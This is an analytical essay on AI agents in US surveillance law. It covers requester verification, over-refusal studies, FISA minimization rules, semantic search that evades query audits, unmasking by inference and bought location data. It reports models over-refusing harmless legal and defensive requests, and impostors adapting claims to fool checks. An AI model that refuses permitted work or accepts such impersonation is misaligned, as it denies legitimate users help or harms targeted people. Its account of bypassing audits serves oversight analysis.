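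The objection has less force for surveillance by the state. Drivers value leniency that protects them from the government, but leniency about searches would exempt the government from its own rules. Still, a strict AI agent could do harm by insisting on small matters. If an FBI agent were searching for a kidnapped child and a supervisor's approval was missing from the form, most people would want the search to go ahead and the approval to be added later. The rules would need an emergency procedure, with someone reviewing each use afterwards, so that obeying the law did not get in the way of finding the child.

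Another objection is that developers would have to choose how an agent interprets the law, and their choice would apply to thousands of searches a day. Some judges follow a statute's wording closely, while others give more weight to its purpose, and the two methods can produce different answers. The workshop considered having agents predict what a court would decide. For a US-person query, the answer could depend on which court, since the trial judge in *Hasbajrami* and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court disagree about whether a warrant is required.

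One reply is to limit refusals to clear cases. American soldiers generally presume that orders are lawful, but may not follow one that is patently illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. An agent could similarly refuse requests that no reasonable lawyer would defend, and send disputed ones to a human lawyer while keeping a record. The choice of method would then matter less, since most methods agree about the clear cases. But this standard would also allow many of the searches that civil-liberties groups object to, because government lawyers can usually defend them reasonably. And if the agent consulted a lawyer about every query, it would lose much of the speed that made it worth using.

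The workshop also raised the risk of discrimination. An agent that judges whether a requester is likely to break the law may, without anyone intending it, use the requester's demographic group as a clue. The proceedings give the example of a model that has learned that men commit more violent crime than women and so refuses a man a request it would have granted a woman. In surveillance, both requesters and targets could face this kind of discrimination. An agent might doubt an officer who writes in imperfect English, or treat an American with a foreign name as a foreigner and so apply weaker protections to her messages.

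Developers can test for this by sending a model pairs of requests that differ only in a name or dialect and comparing the refusals. They can also instruct the agent to rely on records rather than impressions. This works well for requesters, since an agency has records of its employees. For targets there is often no record, and the agent still has to decide whether the person is American to determine which rules apply.

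## What a model should do when it cannot confirm who is asking

The hardest kind of requester for a model is one whose identity no outside system has checked, such as a stranger in an ordinary chat who claims to be a detective on a burglary case and asks whom a suspect met in March. The model still has to respond, and refusing also does harm if the claim is true.

### One answer for everyone who sends the same words

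If a detective and a stalker send identical messages, the model has no basis for helping one and refusing the other. Its answer is in effect a policy for everyone who might send that message, which is why Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message.

A short calculation shows when the policy should be to help. Let *p* be the share of senders who may lawfully make the search, *b* the benefit of helping one of them, and *h* the harm of helping anyone else. Helping everyone brings an average benefit of *pb* per sender and an average harm of (1 − *p*)*h*. The benefit is larger when

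*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

If helping a stalker does 20 times as much harm as helping a detective does good, then *b* is 1, *h* is 20, and the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. Nineteen honest detectives for every stalker would fall just short, because their combined benefit of 19 is less than the harm of 20.

The model cannot observe *p* but can estimate it from evidence about the sender. The table shows a hypothetical group of 1,000 senders, half of them legitimate. In this group, 80% of the legitimate senders and 40% of the others say they are detectives, and 90% of the legitimate senders but only 1% of the others have a credential that an outside system has checked.

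| Evidence about the sender | Legitimate senders | Illegitimate senders | Legitimate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| A typed claim to be a detective | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| The same claim, once 80% of illegitimate senders make it | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| A checked credential | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| A checked credential, if 50 of the illegitimate senders are real officers | 450 | About 50 | 90% |

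A typed claim to be an officer that is twice as common among genuine officers raises the legitimate share from 50% to 67%. But helping the 600 people who make that claim would do 400 units of good and 4,000 of harm. A credential that is ninety times as common among genuine officers raises the share to about 99%, well above the threshold for helping, although the 50 legitimate senders without one would get no help.

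The last row includes real officers who abuse their position. Techdirt's *US Marshal Indicted For Abusing Access To Cell Location Data* (2022) describes an officer whom prosecutors charged with using phone-location data for personal searches. If a tenth of the illegitimate senders are officers like him, that tenth will have credentials as often as their colleagues do, and the legitimate share drops below the threshold. The model would then need evidence about the search itself, such as a court's record of the warrant.

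The share of senders who are legitimate to begin with matters as much as the evidence. Suppose ten senders are legitimate for every one who is not, perhaps because only one detective squad can open the tool. Evidence that is twice as common among legitimate senders then raises the odds to 20 to 1, which is exactly the threshold. Typing "I'm a detective" would not be such evidence on that tool, because everyone there could truthfully type it, including a detective looking up an ex-partner.

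### The numbers are open to argument

Nobody has measured *b*, *h* or *p* for surveillance requests, and reasonable people could choose very different values. If the detective is looking for a kidnapped child, the benefit might equal the harm, and the threshold falls to 50%. If the archive belongs to a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband, the harm might be a thousand times the benefit, and the threshold rises to 99.9%. The message may not reveal which case applies.

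The benefit and harm of helping also depend on what people do after a refusal. A detective can read the archive without the model, so helping may save only a few hours. A stalker who already has the archive can read it too, which reduces the harm the model adds. The model makes more difference when the requester could not do the task without it, for example because the archive is too large for one person to read.

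The formula also doesn't account for who benefits and who is harmed. The detective and the public benefit, while the harm falls on someone who is not in the conversation and can't object. People who think that nobody should suffer a serious wrong for the sake of many small conveniences would want a higher threshold than the formula gives. But police could fairly object that refusing many requests, each with a small *b*, would add up to many unsolved burglaries.

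The share of legitimate senders is probably the hardest value to estimate. A developer can count surveillance requests but will rarely learn which senders were honest. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints about such impersonation between January 2025 and July 2026. Those scammers mostly wanted money from the people they contacted, so the figure can't be used in the formula, but it does show that claiming to be the police is easy and common.

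### Impostors copy whatever works

A claim is useful evidence only while honest people make it more often than dishonest people do. If models start to accept a certain phrase, impostors will learn it and pass it on. In the table, the legitimate share returns to 50% once impostors claim to be detectives as often as detectives do. If impostors make the claim more often than detectives, it becomes evidence against the sender, and honest officers are worse off for mentioning their job.

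Technology companies have already faced this problem repeatedly with fake police requests. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that the United States has roughly 18,000 police jurisdictions, and that access to a single police email account was enough to deceive a company.

TechRadar's *Hackers posing as law enforcement are tricking Big Tech* explains that companies have since moved towards portals that vet whoever submits a request. Krebs on Security (2024) found that some criminals who sell fake requests had already adapted by offering hacked or fraudulently created accounts on Kodex, a service that helps companies screen out fake police requests.

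So a checked credential can also become less reliable, but more slowly than a phrase. Anyone can copy a sentence for free, while a stolen account costs money, exposes the buyer to prosecution and stops working once someone cancels it. A developer that relies on the ninety-to-one ratio would need to keep checking that it holds.

### Responses between helping and refusing

The model can give a partial response instead of producing the whole list or doing nothing. Each partial response has its own benefit and harm, and therefore its own threshold. If explaining the rules on warrants does a tenth as much good as the full search (0.1) and adds harm of 0.01, the threshold is about 9%. A model could then reasonably explain the law to a group of senders for whom it should not search the archive.

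The model can explain when someone may lawfully read another person's stored mail. An experienced detective would learn little from this. A spouse who has guessed a password may learn that reading the mail could be a crime, and stop. An impostor could also learn what a convincing story should contain, but the same information is in any textbook on criminal procedure, so the added risk to the targeted person is small.

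Models often don't combine a warning with a lawful alternative. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave ten models requests for help with crimes, which they built from real court cases. In the US cases, a small Llama 3.1 model withheld help 85% of the time, but only about 1% of its answers combined a warning with a lawful alternative.

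If someone claims to be a detective with a warrant, the model could ask for the legal basis of the request, including which court issued the warrant and which account and dates it covers. A real detective can answer in a minute, and the question may reveal an honest mistake, such as a warrant that covers a different account. An impostor has to give up or invent details that someone could check later.

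Asking for details does little to protect the targeted person unless someone checks the answers. The digital-rights group EFF describes an impostor whose fake warrant worked even though it lacked a form his state required, named an officer who did not exist in the department, and came from a free Proton Mail account. A model that asks for details and then accepts any fluent reply only delays the search. It may even make things worse by treating its own question as a test of identity, the mistake Abbas and Xu observed in chatbots. A model that points out exactly what is missing from a fake warrant also helps the sender write a better one.

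**The model can do the part of the task that is lawful for anyone.** Without opening the archive of the suspect's messages, it could help draft a warrant application, prepare a blank timeline or explain how to preserve email as evidence. This saves the detective some time but doesn't produce the list.

A task can be lawful for anyone and still be dangerous. Anyone may look up property records and read public posts, but a model that combines them could help a stalker find someone's home. A model that cannot confirm who is asking therefore protects the targeted person only if it considers harm as well as legality.

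**The model could refer the request to a supervisor or lawyer and record it.** Where a police force runs the model, a supervisor can check the warrant and the case file, which the model may not have. A record of who asked, what they claimed and what the model did would also discourage officers from searching for personal reasons. Referral makes honest detectives wait, perhaps overnight, and if the model refers every routine request, the lawyers may start to approve them without reading.

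This is probably the best of the four protections for the target, but the supervisor may be part of the abuse, and the log becomes another sensitive file that links the targeted person's name to a crime. In a public chat there is no supervisor to consult, so the model can only suggest that the sender use their department's system, which is available to a detective but usually not to a stalker.

These responses work better together. In the burglary case, the model could explain the warrant rule, offer to help with the application and direct the sender to the department's system. It should also tell the sender that it has not searched the archive. Handing over a shortened list without saying so would be worse than refusing, because the detective might file it as complete and the suspect's privacy would still suffer.

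### How models respond to a stated role

At least one widely used product often helps senders who state no role. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) sent 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to the free, logged-out version of ChatGPT in spring 2026 and reviewed each answer by hand. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 33 of them (60%). One request was for technical specifications for bugging an apartment, which police would normally need a court order to do. Hussain chose the requests to explore the range of possible answers, so the rate does not describe surveillance requests in general. The study also did not test whether legal authority made a difference.

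Stating a respectable role can make a model less helpful. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with about eight billion parameters or fewer, small enough for a law office to run on its own computer. They used 1,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, on topics such as violence and crime. They sent each request alone, then with an opening line that presented the user as a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court. The table shows the share of English requests each model refused.

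| Model | No role | Defence lawyer | Supreme court counsel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

All of these were over-refusals. Qwen was the exception, since it rarely refused anything. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after the polite legal introductions than after a line telling them to ignore their content restrictions.

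Kucherenko and colleagues also asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. With the supreme court introduction, Llama refused 69% of the English versions, up from 19% without it. Gemma and Qwen refused almost none either way. A court that chose Llama and followed the usual advice to describe its role could therefore have ended up with a much less useful tool than one that chose Qwen.

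Larger models have shown a similar pattern in cybersecurity. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in an organised competition. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned authorisation more often when the task sounded dangerous, which would explain part of the gap. But when the researchers reworded requests to remove the mention, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the mention itself also increased refusals.

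Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons. Justifying a request may signal that it is sensitive, or the models may have learned that people who claim authorisation are often trying to trick them. The second would be a crude version of the reasoning in the table of imaginary senders, where a claim that impostors overuse counts against everyone who makes it. This harms honest users. A student defending a network can reword a refused request and try again, but an automated system may leave the network exposed.

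A stated job can also affect how often a model helps with a crime. Wang and colleagues added phrases such as "As a nurse" to their illegal requests, covering 44 occupations in the Chinese cases and 48 in the American ones. GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, models from 2024 and early 2025, gave illegal help more often when the stated job was less prestigious. The effect was small. The published coefficients imply that a 50-point difference on a prestige scale of roughly 100 points changed how often GPT-4o helped by two or three percentage points. Still, the effect gives a dishonest user a reason to claim a low-prestige job rather than pose as a police officer.

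The stated role should have made no difference in either the criminal-law study or the occupation study. The criminal-law requests were harmless whoever sent them, so the threshold for helping was close to zero. The occupation study used requests that were illegal for anyone, so the models should have refused a nurse and a judge alike. Yet in both studies, models refused more often when the stated role had higher status. They may have been reacting to how authoritative a role sounded without working out whether it mattered. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies used different models and tasks.

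The most recent of these studies, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), covers many more models than the others. It tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, on requests to gain power or take it from others, such as getting a promotion at a colleague's expense. On average the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take someone's power for oneself. For requests of this last kind, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when one person would lose power to 41.3% when a whole society would.

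The user's existing position mattered much less. Martorell and colleagues described users as newcomers, established or dominant, and found no clear effect within any single type of request, though refusals rose slightly with status when they combined all three types. Models refused requests set in government more often than average. If surveillance requests follow the same pattern, models would refuse an official who wants to monitor a whole city more often than one who wants to follow a single person, whatever rank either claims. The choice of model could matter even more, since average refusal rates on the power requests ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%. Reasoning may also change these rates, since it lowered refusals in a preliminary test of eight models.

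None of these experiments tested whether a model can tell an authorised search from an unauthorised one. The power requests specified no illegal means and did not depend on a warrant or an official's approval. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) includes twelve requests about building a surveillance state, but its comparisons change which government a request names, not the requester's legal authority. The hiring experiment by Roy and colleagues did vary permission, but only a recruiter's permission to waive a job requirement.

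A direct test would send current models the same mail archive and the same request many times, changing only the evidence of the requester's authority. The versions would include no claim, a typed claim, a checked warrant for March, and a checked warrant for a different month. The researchers would count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful searches, because a model that refused every version would never search wrongfully but would also refuse a detective with a valid warrant. They should also let the testers playing impostors see which claims work and try again.

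## Whether a model can follow minimization procedures

An NSA analyst who reads foreign intercepts has a verified login and usually a lawful reason to read them. Minimization procedures govern what the analyst may then do with an American's messages, and an agency that gives the analyst a model needs it to follow them too. FISA defines them as procedures, adopted by the Attorney General, that are reasonably designed to "minimize the acquisition and retention, and prohibit the dissemination" of non-public information about US persons who have not consented, as far as the country's need for foreign intelligence allows. The definition also requires agencies to generally hide a US person's identity when they share information, unless readers need to know it to understand the intelligence or judge its importance. Agencies may also keep and share evidence of a crime.

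Each agency writes its own detailed minimization procedures, which the surveillance court reviews. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the court approved revised versions for the NSA, FBI, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center. The NSA's and FBI's separate rules for searches stayed the same. The example below follows the 2024 text, so some details may have changed.

### One email thread, from collection to deletion

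Suppose a foreign arms dealer in Istanbul exchanges a dozen emails with Dana Reyes, a US citizen who runs a shipping firm in Baltimore. Most are about crates of "machine parts". In one, Reyes apologises for a slow reply and explains that her brother Paul is having heart surgery. The NSA targets the dealer's account under Section 702, then still in force, and collects the whole thread on 1 April 2025.

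The NSA rarely has proof of anyone's citizenship, so its *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) tell analysts what to presume. Analysts presume that a person known to be in the United States is a US person, unless they have good reason to believe otherwise. They presume that a person who is abroad, or whose location they don't know, is not a US person. The Baltimore phone number under Reyes's signature is probably enough to protect her. If she had signed as "D" from a webmail address, the NSA would have presumed that she was foreign.

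A model can apply these presumptions without establishing anyone's citizenship. It may do this better than a busy analyst, because it can read all twelve emails and notice a remark about voting in Maryland in the ninth. Permanent residence is harder to spot. Anyone known to have ever held a green card is presumed to be a US person until the NSA has consulted its lawyers and obtained a court order or the official form for giving up residence, so the model would need immigration records to apply this rule. Paul also has some protection, although he never wrote to the dealer, because a message that mentions a US person "concerns" that person under the procedures unless it reveals only public information.

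Next the NSA has to decide what to keep. Analysts should destroy information about a US person as soon as they can tell that it is clearly irrelevant and contains no evidence of a crime. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found in 2014 that the NSA rarely deleted anything on this ground, because an analyst would have to conclude that a message was useless to every other analyst, now and in the future. Even the email about Paul's surgery, which looks irrelevant, is hard to judge by that standard. A model has the same difficulty unless someone tells it what the other analysts are working on.

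The NSA can keep unassessed messages for up to five years after the certification that authorised their collection expires. If that certification expires on 17 March 2026, the NSA can keep the thread until 17 March 2031, nearly six years after collecting it.

An analyst who searches for the dealer's address also gets Reyes's side of the conversation, but this is not a US-person query. If the FBI also has the thread, an agent who searches for Reyes's own address is making a US-person query. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (2026), a note in the Texas Law Review, the agencies share a standard that requires a foreign-intelligence purpose, search terms that are not too broad, and a factual justification recorded before the search. FBI agents also need approval from a supervisor or lawyer. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the Justice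 Department must review every US-person query by the FBI within 180 days.

Even the FBI has had trouble identifying which of its searches these rules cover. It once proposed to log all its search terms without marking which ones belonged to Americans. In 2019, the appeals court above the surveillance court held in *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018* that the statute requires the FBI to mark those terms.

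When the NSA writes a report on the dealer's supply route, it normally masks Reyes's name by replacing it with a label such as "USP1". Just Security explains that a reader who wants the name has to ask the agency, which decides whether the reader has a legitimate need for it and logs the decision. A model writing the report already has the name, but it has no information about why a particular reader might need it.

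Sharing requires finer judgement because the test depends on whom the information is about. Information about foreigners counts as foreign intelligence if it "relates to" protecting the country against threats such as terrorism, while information about a US person must be "necessary" to that protection. In February 2025, the surveillance court reviewed a new programme aimed at foreign drug traffickers. ODNI (2025) reports that the court wanted the NSA's and CIA's procedures to apply the stricter "necessary" test. The targets did not need any link to a foreign power, and the court expected the agencies to pick up a lot of unrelated conversation involving Americans. The court approved the programme in April 2025.

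A model can easily see that Reyes's emails relate to the dealer's business. Whether her name is necessary depends on what the government already knows, such as whether another source has identified the ship.

The NSA must delete the thread in March 2031 unless it has specifically determined that these emails meet the standard for keeping them, or the Justice Department has told it in writing to preserve them for a court case. Software is good at applying deadlines, but by then an AI agent may have copied parts of the thread into its notes, a summary and a search index. Deleting the original emails does not delete those copies.

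| Stage | Fact that decides it | Who has the fact | What a model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-person status | Reyes's location and citizenship | Reyes, passport and immigration offices | Infer location; be told citizenship |
| Retention | Whether any analyst could use the message | Analysts in several agencies | Infer its value for the current task; be told the other needs |
| Query | The purpose and the facts behind it | The person searching | Be told, then compare with the case file |
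| Masking | Whether the reader needs the name | The reader and the agency that wrote the report | Know the name; be told the need |
| Sharing | Whether the information is necessary | Officials who can see the other intelligence | Infer relevance; be told the rest |
| Deletion | Expiry date, legal holds and location of copies | Data labels, Justice Department, system logs | Be told, then apply exactly |

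An authority record like the one described earlier could supply many of these facts, but not the judgements about value and necessity, which even officials often find difficult.

### Looser rules under Executive Order 12333

The NSA might also collect the same emails from a cable abroad under Executive Order 12333. The text would be identical, so a model would need a label on the data to tell which rules apply.

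The rules look similar at first. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) describes the Defense Department's version, which generally allows unassessed information about US persons to be kept for five years and requires searches to be relevant, narrow and justified in writing. The main difference is that the executive branch writes and supervises these rules, which vary between agencies, and no court approves them or hears about violations.

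A model could therefore follow its instructions perfectly and still give Reyes less protection than she would have under Section 702. An agency could choose to apply the stricter rules to both sets of data, which would also make mislabelled data less dangerous. A bill before Congress, H.R. 7901, would add limits on searching and retaining data from surveillance outside FISA.

### Finding an American without typing a name

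Just Security argues that language models weaken the query rules because those rules depend on somebody typing an identifier. An ordinary search engine records which documents contain each word. A semantic search engine uses a language model to turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question in the same way and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to it.

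An analyst could ask such a system who is helping the dealer move goods through the U.S. East Coast. Reyes's emails might come up first, although nobody entered her name, her address or the word "shipping". An auditor who later reviewed the list of search terms that identify Americans would find nothing about her.

The surveillance court has dealt with part of this problem. In 2023 the NSA excluded "processing" from its definition of a query. Processing includes machine-initiated actions that identify, label or organise raw data, but not actions that show information to a person or use it in an investigation or analysis. The court accepted the change, reasoning that privacy concerns arise when a person or an algorithm inspects or uses the information. Its example was software that adds an American to a no-fly list with no human involved. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that analyses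 data on arrival but returns results only when an analyst runs a proper query.

On that reasoning, a model may index Reyes's emails overnight without making a query, but it makes one when it shows them to the analyst. The analyst's question therefore needs a foreign-intelligence purpose and a written reason. It is unclear from the public rulings whether the question counts as a US-person query, which would require extra record-keeping and, at the FBI, extra approval.

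*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* concludes that current AI probably cannot run queries by itself, because it could not give a factual reason for a query without first looking at protected data. This seems too strong, because a model could write the reason from a case file before it opens the database, as an FBI agent does. The model could not confirm that the file was accurate, but agents also often rely on files that other people wrote.

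Defenders of automation can also reply that software keeps better records than people do. A database can log each query, the messages it returned and who saw them. It could also apply the rule to results instead of search terms, holding back any message that involved a presumed US person until the analyst gave a reason for seeing it. That would protect Reyes whether or not anyone searched for her name.

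This version of the rule could be slow, because many foreign targets talk to Americans and an analyst might face a request for approval on every other search. It would also depend on the model classifying people correctly.

### Guessing masked names and writing reasons to keep data

Inference can also undo masking. Suppose USP1 runs a shipping firm in Baltimore according to one NSA report, has five employees according to a second, and visited Istanbul in March according to a third. A model with all three reports and a business directory might identify USP1 as Reyes in seconds. Just Security points out that there would be no unmasking request and perhaps no record, but that the guess could still influence which databases an agency searched next. A wrong guess might do more damage, because it would direct attention to a different shipping agent who had never heard of the dealer.

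People can guess masked names too, and officials who know a subject well have probably always done so. With a model, trying this on every report in the archive takes little effort. The agency could also have a separate model try to identify USP1 from a report, earlier reports and public sources before the report is released, then remove the details that identified her. Sometimes those details are the intelligence the report is meant to convey, and an official would have to decide whether to keep the report useful or protect her identity.

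The third part of Just Security's argument concerns retention. Agencies can keep information longer than five years if they determine it has foreign-intelligence value, and under Executive Order 12333 a senior official may have to put that determination in writing. Writing reasons used to take time, which limited how much an agency could keep. A model could draft 20,000 justifications overnight, and an official who approved them all in an eight-hour day would spend about 1.4 seconds on each.

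The FBI's rules raise a related difficulty. Its *Section 702 Minimization Procedures* (2024) distinguish between information that no one has reviewed and information that someone has reviewed but not found to meet the standard for keeping it. If a model's reading counted as a review, the FBI could move all its unreviewed information into the second category overnight.

A model could also search the store for messages to delete. It could find the email about Paul's surgery the day it arrived and explain why nobody needed it, which human analysts have rarely had time to do. Whether the model increases or reduces retention therefore depends largely on what the agency asks it to do. Agencies have stronger reasons to keep data than to delete it, because an official who deletes a message that later matters may be held responsible. An agency could offset this by requiring the model to write the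 case for deletion as well, and by limiting how many extensions one official may approve in a day.

### How well people follow the same rules

A model could make mistakes in following minimization procedures and still improve on the FBI's record. The surveillance court found in 2018 that the FBI's rules for searches did not comply with the statute. The court's April 2022 opinion described a search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers concluded that only eight of the identifiers searched had strong enough links to foreign influence to meet the standard for a search.

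The figures have since improved. The oversight board reported 98.5% compliance with the latest rules, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The FBI's US-person queries fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in the year to November 2025. They rose in the final year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), which cites an FBI letter to Congress. If the 98.5% rate applied to all 7,413 queries, about 110 broke the rules. The board also worried that agents had become reluctant to run proper queries, a problem similar to over-refusal in AI models.

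These figures leave out an unknown number of searches. The Brennan Center reports that in August 2024 Justice Department officials learned that FBI agents were searching Section 702 data with a "filtering" tool, a dropdown menu for narrowing results. The FBI's *Section 702 Querying Procedures* (2024) do not count sorting results by date as a query, and agents may have seen choosing from a menu as much the same thing. But the tool could single out an American's messages, and the FBI did not count or track those searches. According to Just Security, the government acknowledged that agents had probably followed none of the steps that Congress required in 2024.

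The FBI stopped using that tool. The Brennan Center (2026) relays reports that the surveillance court found a similar tool in March 2026, also without tracking or audits. The American Prospect (2026), citing a New York Times story about the administration's talking points, says the court ordered agencies to redesign their filter tools. On 24 November, EPIC sued ODNI for the unpublished opinion, which contains the details.

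Two critics of the programme also give warnings. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator on the Intelligence Committee, wrote to colleagues that searches in the category covering American politicians, activists and journalists more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI would not explain why. The increase is not itself evidence of violations. Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center lawyer, told Congress that the Justice Department's inspector general had found fewer violations but thought it much too soon to conclude that the pattern was over.

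In *Reimagining Surveillance Law*, Berman (2023) argues that most violations are unintentional and that violations keep happening because of how surveillance works. Officials whose job is to prevent attacks give security more weight than privacy. Secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing mistakes, and nobody argues against an agent's choice of search term. Agencies have also misunderstood their own technology, sometimes for years.

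Replacing an agent with a model would remove few of these causes. A model told to find threats may also favour the mission, the work would still be secret, and the system would be more complicated and so easier for agencies to misunderstand. Automation could also lead to more violations by increasing the number of searches. At the FBI's reported error rate, a million searches a year would produce 15,000 violations. A model might also repeat one misreading of a rule in every case, although the agency could then correct it everywhere at once.

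Software could do more about the lack of an opponent than about the other causes. Berman doubts that agencies could assign a person to argue against every query. A second model could do this at little cost, with instructions to look for a missing fact or a narrower search. It would need access to the case file and independence from the team that wanted the results.

Berman also recommends rules with a safety margin, modelled on the Miranda warnings that police must give suspects before questioning them in custody. Under the Miranda rule, courts exclude some voluntary confessions to make sure they exclude the coerced ones. A model could similarly treat any search likely to turn up an American as a US-person query. This would cover the filter menu and the question about the east coast, but it would also require extra paperwork for searches that turned out to involve only foreigners.

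### Whether a trained model has "collected" its data

So far the model has read Reyes's emails from a database. An agency could also train a model on them, which creates a different legal problem. Under Executive Order 12333, an agency's duties to protect information about Americans begin once it has "collected" the information. Agencies generally define that as the point when one of their offices receives it. Commercial models are trained on huge amounts of web text full of personal details, so an agency that bought one might have "collected" information about millions of Americans.

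ODNI addressed this in interim guidance in November 2024. Under the guidance, which Feldman analyses, buying a model does not by itself count as collecting its training data. Whether it counts depends on the facts, in particular whether the agency can get the data in its original form, and whether it has the authority and intention to do so. If an agency trains the model further on protected information, or connects it to a database of such information, the usual rules on use, searches, retention and sharing apply. An agency that wants to use FISA data in this way must first coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI. Under the guidance, the rules on queries may also apply to prompts that users give the retrained model. ODNI committed to reviewing the guidance every six months, but Feldman found no public revision.

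Feldman supports the part about buying models and objects to the part about retraining them. Training adjusts a model's weights slightly in response to each document and does not store the document as a separate record. If the NSA trained a model on Reyes's thread and had to delete the thread in 2031, the only reliable way to remove its influence would be to retrain the model without it. A rule on sharing the minimum necessary also makes little sense, because nobody can share only part of a working model. Feldman expects cautious agencies to give up on building their own models and buy commercial ones they cannot inspect.

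The objection about deletion is convincing, but the objection to treating prompts as queries is weaker. Feldman reasons that a prompt retrieves no record, which is technically true. Still, if an analyst asks who ships goods for the dealer and the model answers "Dana Reyes", the effect on Reyes is the same as if her name had come from a database.

Feldman proposes exempting models that have filters to block personal details and whose developers can show that the models do not memorise or reveal protected information. The guidance's critics and defenders could probably agree that a model should be judged by what its users can get out of it, but it is hard to prove that a model won't reveal protected information. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and a model that never repeats Reyes's sentences might still reveal what she did. A filter that removed her name could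 still let through "a shipping agent in Baltimore whose brother had heart surgery".

Keeping the emails in a database that the model consults avoids much of this trouble, because the NSA can delete them there and log each time the model reads them. Feldman points out that this approach can be slower and may work less well than a retrained model. The agency would also have to delete the emails' embeddings, since researchers have reconstructed short texts from embeddings alone. The database still seems the better choice for data with a deletion date.

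### What a fair test would measure

A Just Security article argues that Congress should make agencies show that retention limits, masking and query rules still work when models are in use. A convincing test would need an invented archive of thousands of threads like Reyes's, in which the testers know who is American, which messages matter and which searches are justified. Trained analysts would do the same tasks under the same time pressure, so that the model's errors could be compared with theirs.

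Some cases should leave out a fact that the rules require, such as a certification's expiry date or a supervisor's approval. The model should ask for the missing fact, and the testers should count how often it invents or assumes it. Other cases should add a fact halfway through, such as a mention of a green card in the ninth email, to see whether the model changes how it treats the first eight. At least one case should involve an immediate threat to someone's life, because the NSA's procedures allow the agency to depart from them in such an emergency if it reports what it did.

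For searches, the testers would ask questions that name nobody and record how often an American's messages reached the analyst without the required reason, and how often the model blocked a justified search. For masking, they would give finished reports, some masked by the model and some by people, to a second model with internet access and compare how many names it recovered from each group. For retention, they would plant worthless messages and count how many the model found a reason to keep, then mix in some false justifications to see whether the approving official noticed. After deletion, they would question the system about Reyes and search its notes and indexes for her.

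Testers should report the number of violations to expect at the agency's real search volume as well as the error rate, because a model with half the FBI's error rate that ran a hundred times as many searches would commit fifty times as many violations. They should take the count from the database's record of which messages reached whom, since the FBI's official totals missed the searches that agents made through a menu.

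## Whether legality is the right test for data bought from brokers

Court-approved rules limited how the NSA could collect and use Dana Reyes's emails. But an agency that wanted to know where she had been might have bought her phone's location records from a company without involving a court. Intelligence officials call this commercially available information, meaning data that anyone can buy, including a government agency. Agencies hold that such purchases are lawful, so a model that accepted their view and judged requests only by their legality would usually help analyse the data.

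### From a weather app to an agency

Suppose Reyes installs a free weather app and lets it use her location. Her location can then leave the phone in two main ways. A broker may have paid the app's developer to include code that sends her coordinates straight to the broker. Or the app may sell its advertising space by auction. While the forecast loads, the app sends an advertising exchange her location, phone model and advertising ID, a string of characters that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. The exchange passes these details to many possible advertisers. The winning bidder shows her an advertisement, but the losing bidders also receive her location, and some companies bid mainly to collect it.

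In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a broker called Mobilewalla had gathered more than 500 million advertising IDs, paired with precise locations, from auctions and other brokers over two and a half years.

Agencies often buy data through several intermediaries. Ankney's *Data Mining* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation of Near Intelligence, which bought data from brokers that normally supply advertisers. Near sold the data to government contractors, who passed it to military and intelligence agencies. The company claimed to have data on more than a billion devices. The developer of the weather app may have no idea that the government ends up with the data.

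The record an agency receives has an advertising ID, a place and a time, but no name. Still, a phone that is usually at one house in Baltimore at night and at a small shipping firm during the day probably belongs to Reyes.

### Why agencies think they can buy without a warrant

The agencies' legal argument starts from how the government obtained the data in the leading cases. In *Carpenter*, police used a court order that the phone companies had to obey. In *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026, police investigating a bank robbery had a warrant requiring Google to report which phones had been within 150 metres of the bank. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more detail on nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though it covered only two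 hours of each person's movements. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough.

Agencies reply that they compel nobody when they buy data, because the broker wants to sell it. Police may generally buy what is on sale to the public. The Supreme Court held in *Maryland v. Macon* (1985) that a detective who bought magazines in an adult bookshop had not searched or seized anything.

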